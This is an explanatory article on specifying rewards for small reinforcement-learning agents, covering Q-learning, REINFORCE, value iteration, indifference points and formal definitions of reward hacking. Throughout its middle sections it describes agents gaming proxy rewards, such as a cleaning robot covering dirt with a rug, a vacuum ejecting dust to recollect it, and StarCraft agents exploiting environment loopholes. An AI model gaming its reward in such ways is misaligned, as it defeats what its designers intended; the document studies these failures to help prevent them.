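# Specifying reward for small learning agents: how reward rules and thresholds shape what a network learns

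## What a reward rule is and how a small agent learns from it

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn reward, without being shown the right action. A designer writes a reward rule, a formula or short program that sets how much reward the agent gets, for what and when. A learning method then shifts the agent's behaviour towards whatever has earned more reward. The designer has a task in mind, such as crossing a room or sorting good items from bad ones, but the agent learns about that task only through the numbers the rule produces. Sutton and Barto (2018) therefore say in *Reinforcement Learning*, the standard textbook of the field, that rewards must "truly indicate what we want accomplished".

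Researchers can most easily study whether an agent learns the best possible behaviour under a reward rule when the agent is very small, because they can then calculate that behaviour and compare it with what the agent learned.

### A gridworld

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a teaching program in which an agent moves around a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the top-left corner and has to reach a goal in the opposite corner. Two cells are pits, which end the attempt, and two are walls. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall or off the grid leaves it where it was. The reward rule gives +10 for reaching the goal, −10 for falling into a pit, and −0.1 for any other step, including a bump against a wall.

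Each cell is a state, a situation the agent can be in, and the four moves are its actions. An episode is one run from the start to the goal or a pit. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. It can specify a single action ("in this cell, go right") or give each action a probability.

A world like this is a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, and a reward for each step. "Markov" means that the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action. A rule that gives a reward on the tenth correct answer breaks this restriction unless the state includes a running count. According to *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field (Murphy, 2024), many natural goals have the same difficulty. In the video game Minecraft, for instance, a single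 moment of play may not show whether the agent has sheared a sheep to get wool.

### Return and discounting

The agent's aim is the return, the total reward from a given moment to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The shortest route to the goal in Jueng's grid takes eight steps. The first seven each give a reward of −0.1, and the last gives 10. Without discounting (γ = 1), the return is 9.3. With Jueng's usual γ of 0.95, the goal reward shrinks to 10 × 0.95⁷, or about 6.98, the step penalties total about 0.60, and the return is 6.38.

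Murphy treats the discount factor, like the reward, as the designer's choice, because it too has to reflect the behaviour the designer wants. For example, in an exercise in Sutton and Barto, a designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and zero at all other times, without discounting, and finds that the robot never gets any better at escaping. Any route out has a return of 1, whether it takes ten steps or ten thousand, so a robot that always gets out eventually already receives the maximum return. Either a discount factor below 1 or a small penalty per step would give faster escapes a higher return.

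Too much discounting causes a different problem. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, so every move that does not end the episode is worth −0.1, and the agent has no reason to prefer one direction over another until it is beside the goal or a pit. When Jueng trained agents for 600 episodes at different settings, those with γ at 0.5 and 0.95 reached the best undiscounted return of 9.3, while those with γ = 0 never solved the task and finished at −6.1.

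### Calculating the best policy

The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected return under the reward rule as written. If the designer knows how the world works, the agent need not learn anything for the designer to find it. The method is value iteration. It gives each state s a value V(s), initially zero, and then sweeps through the states again and again, applying

V(s) ← max over a of [r + γV(s′)]

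where s′ is the state to which action a leads. (If the action can lead to several states, the formula averages over them.) The state beside the goal gets a value of 10. The state one step further back gets −0.1 + 0.95 × 10 = 9.4, the next 8.83, and so on back to the start, which reaches 6.38 after eight sweeps. The optimal policy is then to take, in each state, the action that gave the maximum. Each sweep reduces the largest remaining error by at least the factor γ, so the method always arrives at the right values, provided that γ is below 1 and that the list of states is short enough to sweep through.

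### Q-learning

An agent usually has no map to calculate with and has to learn from the steps it takes. Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989, keeps a table with one number Q(s,a) for every state and action. The number estimates the return from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Jueng's grid needs a table of 25 × 4 = 100 numbers. After every step the agent changes one of them:

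Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The first two terms in the brackets add the reward just received to the discounted value of the best action in the next state, which gives a new estimate. Subtracting the old estimate gives the error, and the update adds a fraction α of that error to the table entry.

Suppose that α is 0.3, γ is 0.95 and the table starts at zero. In its first successful episode the agent passes through a cell two steps from the goal, which we can call B, and then a cell one step from it, A. The step from B to A earns −0.1, and A's entries are still zero, so the entry for that step becomes 0.3 × (−0.1) = −0.03. The step from A into the goal earns 10, and because the episode ends there, no future value is added. Its entry becomes 0.3 × 10 = 3. When the agent next steps from B to A, the best entry at A is 3, and the update is

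−0.03 + 0.3 × [−0.1 + 0.95 × 3 − (−0.03)] = 0.804

The step now looks good instead of slightly bad. The goal's value spreads backwards in this way, by at most one cell per visit. If the agent repeats the same eight-step route, the estimate for the opening move cannot rise before the eighth run, and the penalty for each step delays that rise further.

None of this happens until the agent has found the goal, and an agent that always took the action with the highest estimate might never find it. The usual remedy is ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise picks the one with the highest estimate. This method is crude because it ignores how far apart the estimates are. Murphy shows that with two actions and ε = 0.1, the agent takes the apparently worse action 5% of the time whether the estimates are 1 and 9 or 4.9 and 5.1. The method also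 does little to help the agent reach rewards many steps away. Eight routes lead to Jueng's goal in the minimum of eight moves, and an agent that moves entirely at random follows one of them in 8 out of 4⁸ attempts, or one in 8,192. It reaches the goal more often than that by longer routes, unless a pit ends the attempt first.

Q-learning with a table is guaranteed to converge to the correct values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and α shrinks on a suitable schedule. This holds however badly the agent behaves while it learns. Jueng's agents learned the best route even at ε = 1, when every training move was random.

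### REINFORCE

Q-learning estimates values and derives a policy from them. Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. The simplest, REINFORCE, goes back to work that Ronald Williams published in 1987 and 1992. The agent runs a whole episode, and then, for each action a that it took in a state s, it changes the policy's adjustable numbers θ:

θ ← θ + αG∇ln π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in state s, and the gradient ∇ln π(a|s) points in the direction of change in θ that most increases this probability. G is the return from that step onwards, and it scales the update. A large positive return makes the episode's actions much more likely, a small positive return makes them slightly more likely, and a negative return makes them less likely.

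For example, an agent might make a single decision between two actions, left and right. Its policy holds a preference number for each action and turns these into probabilities with the softmax formula, which makes each probability proportional to e raised to the preference. The preferences start equal, so each action has a probability of 50%. If the agent goes right and receives a return of 10, then with α = 0.1 the preference for right rises by 0.5 and the preference for left falls by 0.5, which raises the probability of going right to 73%. A return of 5 would instead raise it to 62%, a return of −10 would lower it to 27%, and a return of zero would leave it at 50%.

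The last case matters a great deal for reward rules that give reward only for success. If an episode contains no reward, G is zero at every step, so the agent does not change and does not learn to avoid what it did.

The standard refinement subtracts a baseline b from the return, so that the update uses G − b. The baseline is usually an estimate of the return from the current state. If the agent expects 4, a return of 10 counts as +6 and a return of zero as −4, so the agent now learns from failures too. Subtracting the baseline leaves the average update unchanged and makes individual updates less noisy. In a small test world, Sutton and Barto found that REINFORCE with a baseline learned much faster and could use a step size sixteen times as large. But the baseline is estimated from returns the agent has already received. If every return so far has been zero, the baseline settles at zero too,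 and the agent again learns nothing from failures.

REINFORCE needs no separate exploration rule as long as the policy keeps some probability on every action. It assigns credit less precisely than Q-learning. A successful episode makes every action in it more likely, including detours, so it takes many episodes to distinguish useful actions from useless ones.

### What a network adds, and what "small" means

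In a table, entries are separate, so an update for one cell of the grid leaves the others unchanged. A neural network computes its values or probabilities from a description of the state, using weights that all states share. An update for one state therefore also changes behaviour in states that the network represents similarly, which is why networks can handle states that were not in their training. But as Sutton and Barto point out, once states outnumber weights, making the estimate for one state more accurate makes others less accurate, and the states that the agent visits most have the most influence on the weights.

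Their corridor example shows how much this can lower an agent's return. The agent has to cross three cells at −1 per step, and in the middle cell the actions "left" and "right" are swapped. An agent with a table would learn right, left, right, for a return of −3. Sutton and Barto gave their agent a description in which all three cells look the same, so it must behave identically in each. Its best policy is to go right with a probability of about 0.59, which gives an average return of about −11.6. An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.1 has to favour one direction everywhere, and its average return is below −44. The reward rule and its optimal policy are the same for all of these agents.

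Q-learning is also no longer guaranteed to converge when a network replaces the table, because each update changes the estimates that later updates use as targets. Murphy gives a well-known example that uses a related method and a weighted sum instead of a network. It has seven states and a reward of zero everywhere, so the correct value of every state is zero, yet the weights grow without limit.

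"Small" agents here are tables like Jueng's, perceptrons (single units that answer yes or no depending on whether a weighted sum of their inputs passes a threshold) and networks of up to a few hundred units. Current research still uses such agents. For example, *Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026) trains networks with two layers of 64 units by REINFORCE with a learned baseline, and repeats the training from eight random starting points. Training agents this small repeatedly takes little compute, and in a small enough world value iteration can compute the correct answer to check against. But small worlds can make learning too easy to reveal differences between settings. Nearly all of the settings that Jueng tried on the grid eventually succeeded, and the paper warns teachers not to conclude that such settings do not matter.

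### The optimal policy and the learned policy

A reward rule determines both which policy is optimal and which updates the agent receives while learning. Designers tend to check the optimal policy but forget about the updates.

Two reward rules can have the same optimal policy but differ in how much an agent learns from its early attempts. Suppose we simplify Jueng's rule to +10 for the goal and zero for everything else, and keep γ at 0.95. The shortest safe route to the goal is still the best policy from every cell. Under the original rule, an agent that falls into a pit receives a large negative return, and REINFORCE makes the moves that led there less likely. Under the simplified rule, the same fall has a return of zero, so without a baseline the agent learns nothing until it first reaches the goal. Sutton and Barto describe a similar pair of rules for balancing a pole on a cart. One gives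 +1 for every step that the pole stays up, and the other uses discounting and gives −1 only when the pole falls. Under both rules, the best policy is to balance the pole for as long as possible.

Two learning algorithms can also learn different behaviour from the same reward rule. In Sutton and Barto's cliff-walking example, an agent crosses a grid with a cliff along one edge. Each step gives a reward of −1, and falling off the cliff gives −100 and returns the agent to the start. Q-learning finds the optimal policy, which runs right along the edge. Sarsa, a closely related algorithm, replaces the maximum in the update with the value of the action the agent actually takes next, including random actions. At ε = 0.1, each step along the edge has a 2.5% chance of being a random move over it, an expected loss of at least 2.5, so Sarsa learns a longer path away from the cliff. The Sarsa agent collects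 more reward during training because the Q-learning agent keeps falling off. If ε shrinks gradually to zero, both learn the path along the edge.

Even a single agent with a sound reward rule and plenty of training time can learn a slightly imperfect policy. Jueng ran Q-learning for 50,000 episodes from each of ten random starting points and compared the results with value iteration. On average, the learned policy chose an optimal action in 98.5% of the twenty cells where the agent has a choice, and no policy was wrong in more than one cell. The errors were far from the start, in cells that the agent rarely visited and so rarely updated.

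Comparing the learned policy with the optimal one is most useful when an agent misbehaves. If they match and the agent still does not do what the designer wanted, the reward rule is at fault. If they differ, the rule may be sound, and the cause may be too little exploration, missing updates, or a network that cannot represent the better policy. Jueng's agents kept ending up in a pit after a change to one reward. Jueng could tell these cases apart only by running value iteration on the edited rule.

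## Writing down the task and choosing which events earn reward

A designer can find fault with a reward rule only by comparing it with a task measure, a score of success at the intended task that plays no part in training. For Jueng's grid, this could be the share of episodes that end at the goal. It is best to write the task measure before the reward rule, because a designer who has only the return to judge by can easily mistake a high return for success.

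*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) formally distinguishes a function that scores a whole run from the reward function, which scores a single step. Averaging the whole-run scores over the runs that a policy produces gives a score for the policy. The paper treats whole-run scores as easier to reason about than rewards for single steps. This seems right, since "all the dirt is in the bin at the end" clearly states a cleaning task, while it takes some thought to predict what a robot will do if it earns one point per pickup.

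Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, propose a procedure for turning a task into a reward function. The designer lists everything the agent should achieve and asks why each item matters, until only fundamental objectives remain. For a route planner, "avoid traffic" and "avoid construction" both reduce to "minimise time". The designer then finds a measure for each objective, such as the trip's duration in seconds, before choosing the reward terms. Many objectives have no direct measure and need a stand-in, which can be flawed. For collisions, Shi and Knox suggest peak acceleration, which would miss a slow scrape along a parked car. If an agent can game one stand-in, they recommend using several, chosen so that the agent could game them all at once only by behaving nearly as intended.

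### Outcomes, actions and sensor readings

Suppose a robot has to put dirt in a bin. The designer could reward an action (sucking up dirt), a sensor reading (the floor looks clean) or the outcome itself (dirt arrives in the bin).

Actions are easy to detect and happen early in training, but rewarding them encourages activity even when it doesn't accomplish the task. *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) repeats a textbook example of a vacuum cleaner that ejects dust so it can collect it again. If each pickup earns 1 and ejecting carries no penalty, a robot that alternates between the two earns 20 in a 40-step episode, while a robot that cleans up four pieces of dirt and stops earns 4.

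When reward depends on a sensor reading, an agent can earn it through any action that produces the right reading. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) describes a hypothetical office robot that earns reward when it sees no mess. The robot could earn this reward by cleaning, but also by disabling its vision or covering the mess with something opaque.

Rewarding the outcome matches the task most closely, if the designer describes the outcome completely. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) discusses a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, and the arm flipped the block over instead of stacking it. A fuller description would also require the red block to be the right way up and in line with the blue one. Outcomes also tend to be rare early in training. A robot that acts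 at random must find dirt, pick it up, reach the bin and drop it there before it earns any reward, which is why designers reward actions and sensor readings instead.

### A cleaning gridworld

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes a small world in which a sensor reading can differ from the outcome. A robot moves around a five-by-five grid that contains four pieces of dirt and one bin. The robot has six actions: four moves, "vacuum" and "cover". Vacuuming picks up the dirt in the robot's cell or, at the bin, drops off the piece it is carrying. The robot can carry only one piece at a time. Covering puts a rug over the dirt. An episode lasts 40 steps.

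The task score is the number of pieces of dirt the robot delivers to the bin, up to a maximum of 4. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts the cells, excluding the bin, that do not read as dirty. This count starts at 20 and can reach 24. It goes up by one when the robot picks up a piece of dirt or covers one.

Before training an agent, Osei wrote two policies by hand and ran them on 20 random layouts. A policy that covers dirt averaged 24.0 on the sensor and 0 on the task. A policy that takes dirt to the bin averaged 23.9 on the sensor and 3.6 on the task. The sensor scores are nearly equal, even though only the second policy does the task. Neither policy was learned, so the fault is in the reward rule, and a designer could find it the same way before training an agent.

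With discounting, the rule favours covering a piece over picking it up. A robot that covers a piece can go straight to the next one, while a robot that picks a piece up must visit the bin before it can pick up another. If the detour takes six steps, a discount factor of 0.95 cuts the value of all later pieces by about a quarter.

Osei then trained a deep Q-network, which does Q-learning with a neural network in place of the table. The network had two layers of 128 units and took as input the contents of each cell, the robot's position and whether the robot was carrying dirt. The reward at each step was the change in the sensor reading, plus a small bonus for approaching dirt or the bin. This bonus does not change which policy is optimal. Over 500 episodes on one fixed layout, the task score stayed near zero. When Osei ran the final policy without random exploration, the robot covered two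 pieces of dirt and delivered none. The sensor read 23 and the task score was 0.

### An exact measure of the gap

Osei's proposed fix starts from a cost signal. The robot incurs a cost of 1 each time it covers dirt, and a cost of 1 at the last step if it is still carrying a piece. Each piece of dirt ends the episode in one of four ways:

| What happens to the piece | Gain in sensor reading | Task score | Cost |
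|---|---|---|---|
| Stays on the floor | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Robot covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Robot delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Robot is still carrying it at the end | 1 | 0 | 1 |

In every row, the sensor gain equals the task score plus the cost. Adding up the four pieces gives an identity that holds for any policy and any episode:

proxy total = true total + cost total

Here the proxy total is the gain in the sensor reading over the episode, and the true total is the task score. The identity explains the averages for the hand-written delivery policy, which had a sensor gain of 3.9 and a task score of 3.6, so in roughly three runs out of ten it must have run out of time while still holding a piece.

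The identity also reveals a small error in the reported results. Osei gives the first trained agent a proxy total of 2 and a cost of 2, but a final reading of 23 is a gain of 3. Two covered pieces and one undelivered piece would produce that reading and a cost of 3, but the task score would still be zero.

For the second agent, Osei subtracted twice the cost from the training reward and trained for 800 episodes. The final policy again brought the sensor to 23, but now it covered nothing and delivered two of the four pieces. The proxy total was 3, the true total 2 and the cost 1.

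Osei stresses that this agent never received the task score as a training signal. That is true, but the identity shows how little was missing. Without discounting, and leaving aside the bonus for approaching dirt or the bin, the agent's total reward was

proxy total − 2 × cost total = true total − cost total

so the designer had supplied the task score after all, with an extra penalty for cheating. Anyone who can detect every covering and every undelivered piece can work out the number of deliveries from the sensor. The harder case, in which the designer cannot observe the cheating, lies outside this experiment.

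Osei also shows that if the designer stops an episode before the cost can exceed a limit K, the task score in every episode is at least the proxy total minus K. Osei did not train an agent under such a limit. The guarantee is also weak when the proxy total is low, since a robot that never touches any dirt has a cost of zero and still satisfies it.

### How much the penalty fixed

The second agent clearly behaved better than the first, but the penalty may not have been the reason, and the same method may not work elsewhere.

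Osei trained and tested both agents on a single layout, and says the results may not carry over to other layouts. The method also depends on knowing the exploits in advance. The cost signal has terms for covering and failing to deliver because Osei built the world with those two exploits. If the robot could also push dirt off the grid, the table would need another row and the penalty would need another term.

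The second agent also did not entirely stop exploiting the sensor. Osei describes its policy as free of both covering and abandonment, but without covering, a cost of 1 can only mean that the robot ended the episode carrying an undelivered piece. Osei attributes the shortfall in deliveries to inefficient movement near the edges of the grid. The reward rule may have contributed too, because the identity applies to undiscounted totals and the agent learned with a discount factor of 0.95. The robot receives the pickup reward immediately, while the penalty for not delivering comes at step 40. From 14 steps away, a penalty of 2 is discounted to less than 1, so picking up a piece at least that early yields a net discounted gain even if the robot never delivers it. The network's input also had no step counter, so it did not show how soon the penalty would come.

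The largest doubt is how much the agent depends on demonstrations. A robot acting at random rarely completes a delivery, so Osei recorded 20 episodes of a policy that delivers dirt and drew half of every training batch from them. In an earlier version, newer experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the agent's task score fell back towards that of the first agent. The penalty was evidently not enough to keep the robot delivering once the demonstrations were gone.

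Osei does not make clear whether the first agent also had demonstrations. He describes them only as part of the penalised method, but includes them in a list of settings said to apply to both agents except where noted. If the first agent had none, the two agents differ in penalty, demonstrations and length of training. Training two more agents, one with only the penalty and one with only the demonstrations, would settle which change fixed the problem. The experiment is good evidence that the sensor rule fails, but weaker evidence about what fixed it.

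### When a proxy is hackable

The cleaning robot's proxy failed badly, and it is natural to ask whether a more careful designer could find a safe one. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the question a precise form. Write J₁(π) for the expected return of a policy π under one reward rule and J₂(π) for its expected return under another. The two rules are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

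J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

If one rule is the proxy and the other captures the intended task, this means some change of policy raises the proxy return and lowers the true return. The cleaning gridworld has many such pairs of policies. For example, delivering three pieces and ignoring the fourth scores 23 on the sensor and 3 on the task, whereas covering all four scores 24 on the sensor and 0 on the task.

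Skalse and colleagues illustrate the definition with a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. The true reward is 1 for each clean room. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. It treats some unequal outcomes as equal, but it never reverses a ranking, as long as the robot either cleans a room or does not.

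This safety disappears once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the kitchen, while another flips a coin and cleans only the attic on heads and nothing on tails. The first has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0. The second has a return of 0.5 under both rules. Switching from the first to the second raises the proxy return and halves the true one.

Skalse and colleagues proved that two reward rules can be unhackable over the set of all policies, including random ones, only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. The result holds in any environment with finitely many states and actions.

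Their argument is simplest for policies that can flip a coin at the start of an episode and remember the result, and three of the cleaning robot's policies illustrate it. Cleaning everything is best under both rules, with a true return of 3 and a proxy return of 2. Cleaning nothing is worst under both, with returns of 0. Cleaning only the kitchen has a true return of 1 and a proxy return of 0. If the robot cleans everything with probability λ and otherwise cleans nothing, this mixture has a true return of 3λ and a proxy return of 2λ. It equals the kitchen policy in true return at λ = 1/3 and in proxy return at λ = 0. Between those values, the two rules rank the mixture and the kitchen policy differently. At λ = 1/6, for example, the mixture has a higher proxy return (0.33 against 0) but a lower true return (0.5 against 1).

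There would be no such gap only if the two values of λ were equal for every policy. Each policy would then be the same fraction of the way from worst to best under both rules, so both rules would rank the policies in the same order.

A policy that chooses its action from the current state alone cannot remember a coin flip, so the full proof is harder. The proof uses the fact that return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves the same result another way. If some small adjustment to a policy raises one return and lowers the other, the old and new policies form a reversed pair. If no policy has such an adjustment, the two rules must agree on every ranking. Considering only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that rarely act at random, does not help, because small adjustments are still possible within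 those sets.

Skalse and colleagues showed that for a finite list of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither trivial nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line, a condition they had overlooked. Two policies always break this condition. A proxy must rank them in the right order, in the wrong order or as equal, which makes it equivalent, hackable or trivial, respectively. With three policies, a proxy can rank the best one correctly and tie the other two.

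A hackable proxy will not always lead an agent astray. Hackable means that a harmful change of policy exists, but training may never come near it. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". It counts behaviour with a low proxy return and a high true return as evidence against a proxy, though an agent maximising the proxy will seldom behave that way.

### Proxies that work until an agent optimises them

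Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, start from how designers choose proxies in practice. A designer has some ordinary behaviour in mind and picks a reward that correlates with success under that behaviour. In a traffic simulator, for example, higher average speeds accompany shorter commutes as long as everyone drives normally. But an agent that maximised average speed learned to block the on-ramps, so highway traffic flowed freely while cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

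They therefore define a proxy relative to a base policy. A proxy reward must have a positive correlation r with the true reward over the states and actions that the base policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. This excludes rules that nobody would call a proxy, such as the true reward with its sign reversed, and it tolerates harmless reversals in ranking. It also leads to a guarantee:

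true improvement ≥ (1/r) × [proxy improvement − √((1 − r²)χ²)]

Both improvements are relative to the base policy and measured in standard deviations of the respective reward. χ² measures how much the new policy's visits to states and actions differ from the base policy's. If r is 0.8, the proxy improves by 1 and χ² is 1, the true return must improve by at least 0.5. If χ² is 4 instead, the bound falls to −0.25, so improvement is no longer guaranteed. The bound applies only if the new policy stays within the states and actions that the base policy sometimes visits.

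Laidlaw and colleagues turned the bound into a training method that subtracts a penalty for departing from the base policy. One of their tests used a small world from the AI Safety Gridworlds, a suite that keeps a performance score hidden from the agent. A robot waters tomatoes, but its proxy reward also gives it credit for standing in a sprinkler, where all the tomatoes look watered. The base policy had a true return of 5.86. Training on the proxy alone lowered this to 2.35, while training with the penalty raised it to 9.17, slightly above the 8.54 of an agent trained on the true reward. These are medians of five training runs at the best penalty strength they tried, and a designer would need some measure of performance on the real task to find that strength.

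The definition is awkward because whether an agent counts as hacking depends on the base policy and on when reward arrives. A cleaning robot that covers everything does worse than one that sometimes delivers, but no worse than one that does nothing. Osei's agents earned their sensor reward at pickup, while the task score rises at delivery. For a robot that delivers every piece, the two never fall on the same step, so their correlation is slightly negative and the sensor rule would not qualify as a proxy, even though the totals match over the whole episode.

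Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) build on this approach in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, but object that the earlier method gives only a weak worst-case guarantee. Their agent maximises its return under the worst true reward consistent with the assumed correlation, and it had better worst-case returns across five environments. The correlation still doesn't cover situations that the base policy never encounters. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition in a method that corrects a reward rule from human feedback.

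Designers can also stop training sooner. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) finds that as an agent optimises a proxy, true return often first rises and then falls. The paper derives a stopping point for designers who can bound how far the proxy's direction differs from that of the true reward. But stopping there can lose true reward, because further training would still have helped for most of the possible true rewards.

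### Flawed rewards and flawed environments

The failures described so far came from a fault in the reward. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems, distinguishes these from a second kind of failure, in which the reward is reasonable but the environment has a loophole that its designers did not intend.

Two of their accounts come from the same set of combat tasks in StarCraft II. In one, the designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units, including their shields. Some units can regenerate their shields, so the agents let them recover and damaged them again instead of finishing them off. In the other, the designers left out such intermediate rewards, and the agents' returns rose as hoped. But the agents had learned to run out of the area in which they controlled their units, where the game's built-in program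 took over and fought well. The designers wanted to reward winning, and they fixed the problem by changing what happened at the boundary.

Dharna and colleagues acknowledge that the line between the two kinds is blurred. If the StarCraft designers had penalised agents for leaving the area, the same episode would have counted as a flawed reward. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to pick up a wall and run away behind it for ever, because the playing area had no edge. The researchers added boundary walls and a penalty for going outside. Krakovna and colleagues treat the training environment as part of the task specification, and trace exploits of simulator bugs to assumptions the designer never thought to check.

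Sometimes an agent trains in a learned approximation of its environment. Dharna and colleagues describe an agent that trained inside a neural network's imitation of the game Doom and found movements that stopped monsters' fireballs from forming, which did not work in the real game. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines this failure by analogy with reward hacking, as a case where one policy is better in the model but another is better in reality. For every such pair of policies, there are also two reward rules that rank them in opposite orders in the real environment. The reverse does not hold, so some reward mistakes cannot be reproduced as mistakes about how the world works.

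This distinction means a designer can repair either the reward or the robot's world. Osei changed the cleaning robot's reward, but could instead have removed its "cover" action. The task score could then fall below the proxy total only if the robot still held a piece at the end, and because it can carry only one, the identity limits the difference to 1. A robot that brought the sensor to 24 would have delivered at least three pieces, even with no penalty in the reward rule. Only a designer who controls what the robot can do has this option.

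## Setting the sizes of rewards and penalties

Once a designer has chosen which events earn reward, each event needs a number. The optimal policy depends on how the returns of whole behaviours compare, so a designer can often change one reward a lot without affecting it. The optimal policy changes when the reward passes an indifference point, the size at which two behaviours give equal return. In a small world, a designer can find this point with a few lines of algebra.

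### Calculating an indifference point

In Jueng's five-by-five grid, the goal is eight steps from the start and each of the two pits is four steps away. Suppose that falling into a pit gives a reward of R instead of −10, while the goal still gives 10 and every other step costs c. Walking to a pit then has a return of

−c(1 + γ + γ²) + γ³R

and walking to the goal has a return of

−c(1 + γ + γ² + … + γ⁶) + 10γ⁷

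The first three step costs appear in both returns and cancel out. Setting the returns equal and dividing by γ³ gives the indifference point:

R = 10γ⁴ − c(1 + γ + γ² + γ³)

The goal is four steps further than the pit, so its reward is discounted by four more factors of γ and the agent receives four more step penalties. With c = 0.1 and γ = 0.95, R is 8.145 − 0.371 = 7.774. Jueng found the same threshold numerically by running value iteration on the grid with different pit rewards.

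The discount factor moves this point a long way. Without discounting it is 9.6, and at γ = 0.5 it is only 0.44. A pit reward of 5 leaves the goal optimal at γ = 0.95 but makes the pit optimal at any γ below about 0.85. The discount factor is therefore part of the specification, and a designer who lowers it to make learning easier may change the task without changing any rewards. In the lecture notes *Markov Decision Processes, Part 1* (Gao, 2021), a γ of 0.9 can represent a 10% chance at each step that there is no next step. On that reading, an agent with γ = 0.5 has a one in sixteen chance of surviving the four extra steps to the goal, so even a small reward nearby can be worth more.

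### One behaviour with two causes

Jueng trained Q-learning agents for 600 episodes at ε = 0.3, with the pit reward at +20 and then at +5, using ten random starting points for each value. In all twenty runs, the agent learned a policy that led it into a pit.

At +20, value iteration produces the same policy, so these agents learned the best policy under the rule, and the fault lies in the rule. From the start, the pit is worth 16.86 and the goal 6.38. Even an agent standing next to the goal would get a higher return by turning round and walking three steps to a pit, 17.86 instead of 10.

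At +5, which is below the indifference point, the goal is still optimal, worth 6.38 against about 4.0 for the pit. The agents went to the pit anyway because of an exploration failure. Every training episode ended there, so the goal's reward never entered their tables and they could not have learned that the goal was better.

The original pit reward of −10 did not cause this problem, although the pits were just as close. Falling into a pit at −10 lowers the agent's estimate for its last move, so it tries something else next time, whereas at +5 the fall raises the estimate and the agent goes back. Once its table points towards the nearest pit from every cell, any route to the goal needs at least four moves against the table. At ε = 0.3 the agent makes each such move with probability 0.3/4, or 7.5%, so it follows any given eight-step route to the goal less than once in 30,000 episodes.

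Q-learning is still guaranteed to converge here in principle, because the agent never stops trying random actions, but 600 episodes are far too few. Raising the goal's reward to 100 would not help, since an agent that never reaches the goal receives the same updates regardless of the size of that reward. More random exploration might help, as might starting some episodes near the goal. Neither change would help in the +20 case, where the designer would have to change the reward. The two cases look so alike that Jueng at first mistook the +5 result for reward hacking.

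### How the step cost changes the best route

The step cost has indifference points of its own. Gao works through a well-known grid with three rows and four columns, one exit worth +1 and another worth −1. A move goes in the intended direction 80% of the time and slips to either side 10% of the time each. Gao keeps the exits fixed and varies the reward for entering any other cell:

| Reward per step | Optimal policy |
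|---|---|
| Below −1.6284 | From most cells, head for the nearest exit, even the one worth −1 |
| −0.4278 to −0.0850 | Take a shortest route to +1 and accept some risk of slipping into −1 |
| −0.04 | Take a safer route, with a small remaining risk |
| −0.0221 to 0 | Take no risk at all |
| Above 0 | Never leave |

With a step reward just below zero, the agent next to the −1 exit pushes against a wall until it happens to slip sideways, because each extra step reduces its total reward very little. A designer who saw only this behaviour might suspect a bug.

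The same thing can happen in Jueng's grid. If the penalty for every step, including a bump against a wall, were more than about 4.9, the agent would do better to fall into a pit at −10 than to walk to the goal. Jueng's program lets users set the bump penalty separately, which creates another loophole. If a designer raised the step penalty to 1.5 to make the agent hurry but left the bump penalty at 0.1, the best policy would be to stay in the starting corner and bump into the edge forever, for a return of −2, compared with −2.07 for walking to the goal.

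### Ending an episode as a reward or a penalty

When an episode ends, the agent receives nothing more, so ending has a value of zero. An agent that expects only penalties will therefore prefer to end the episode, while one that expects further reward will prefer to continue. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, prove this for an idealised agent that knows how its environment works. The agent avoids any action that would certainly end its existence if rewards are never negative, but takes such an action whenever it can if all rewards are negative.

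A reward for surviving can make finishing a task a bad choice. Suppose an agent could reach a goal worth 10 on its next step, or stay where it is and earn b per step for ever. Staying is worth b/(1 − γ), so the indifference point is

b = 10(1 − γ)

At a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a per-step bonus must exceed 0.5 before the agent gains more by continuing than by finishing. At γ = 0.99, it only has to exceed 0.1. A bonus of 0.2 per step for staying out of the pits would therefore be harmless at γ = 0.95, but at γ = 0.99 the agent would never finish.

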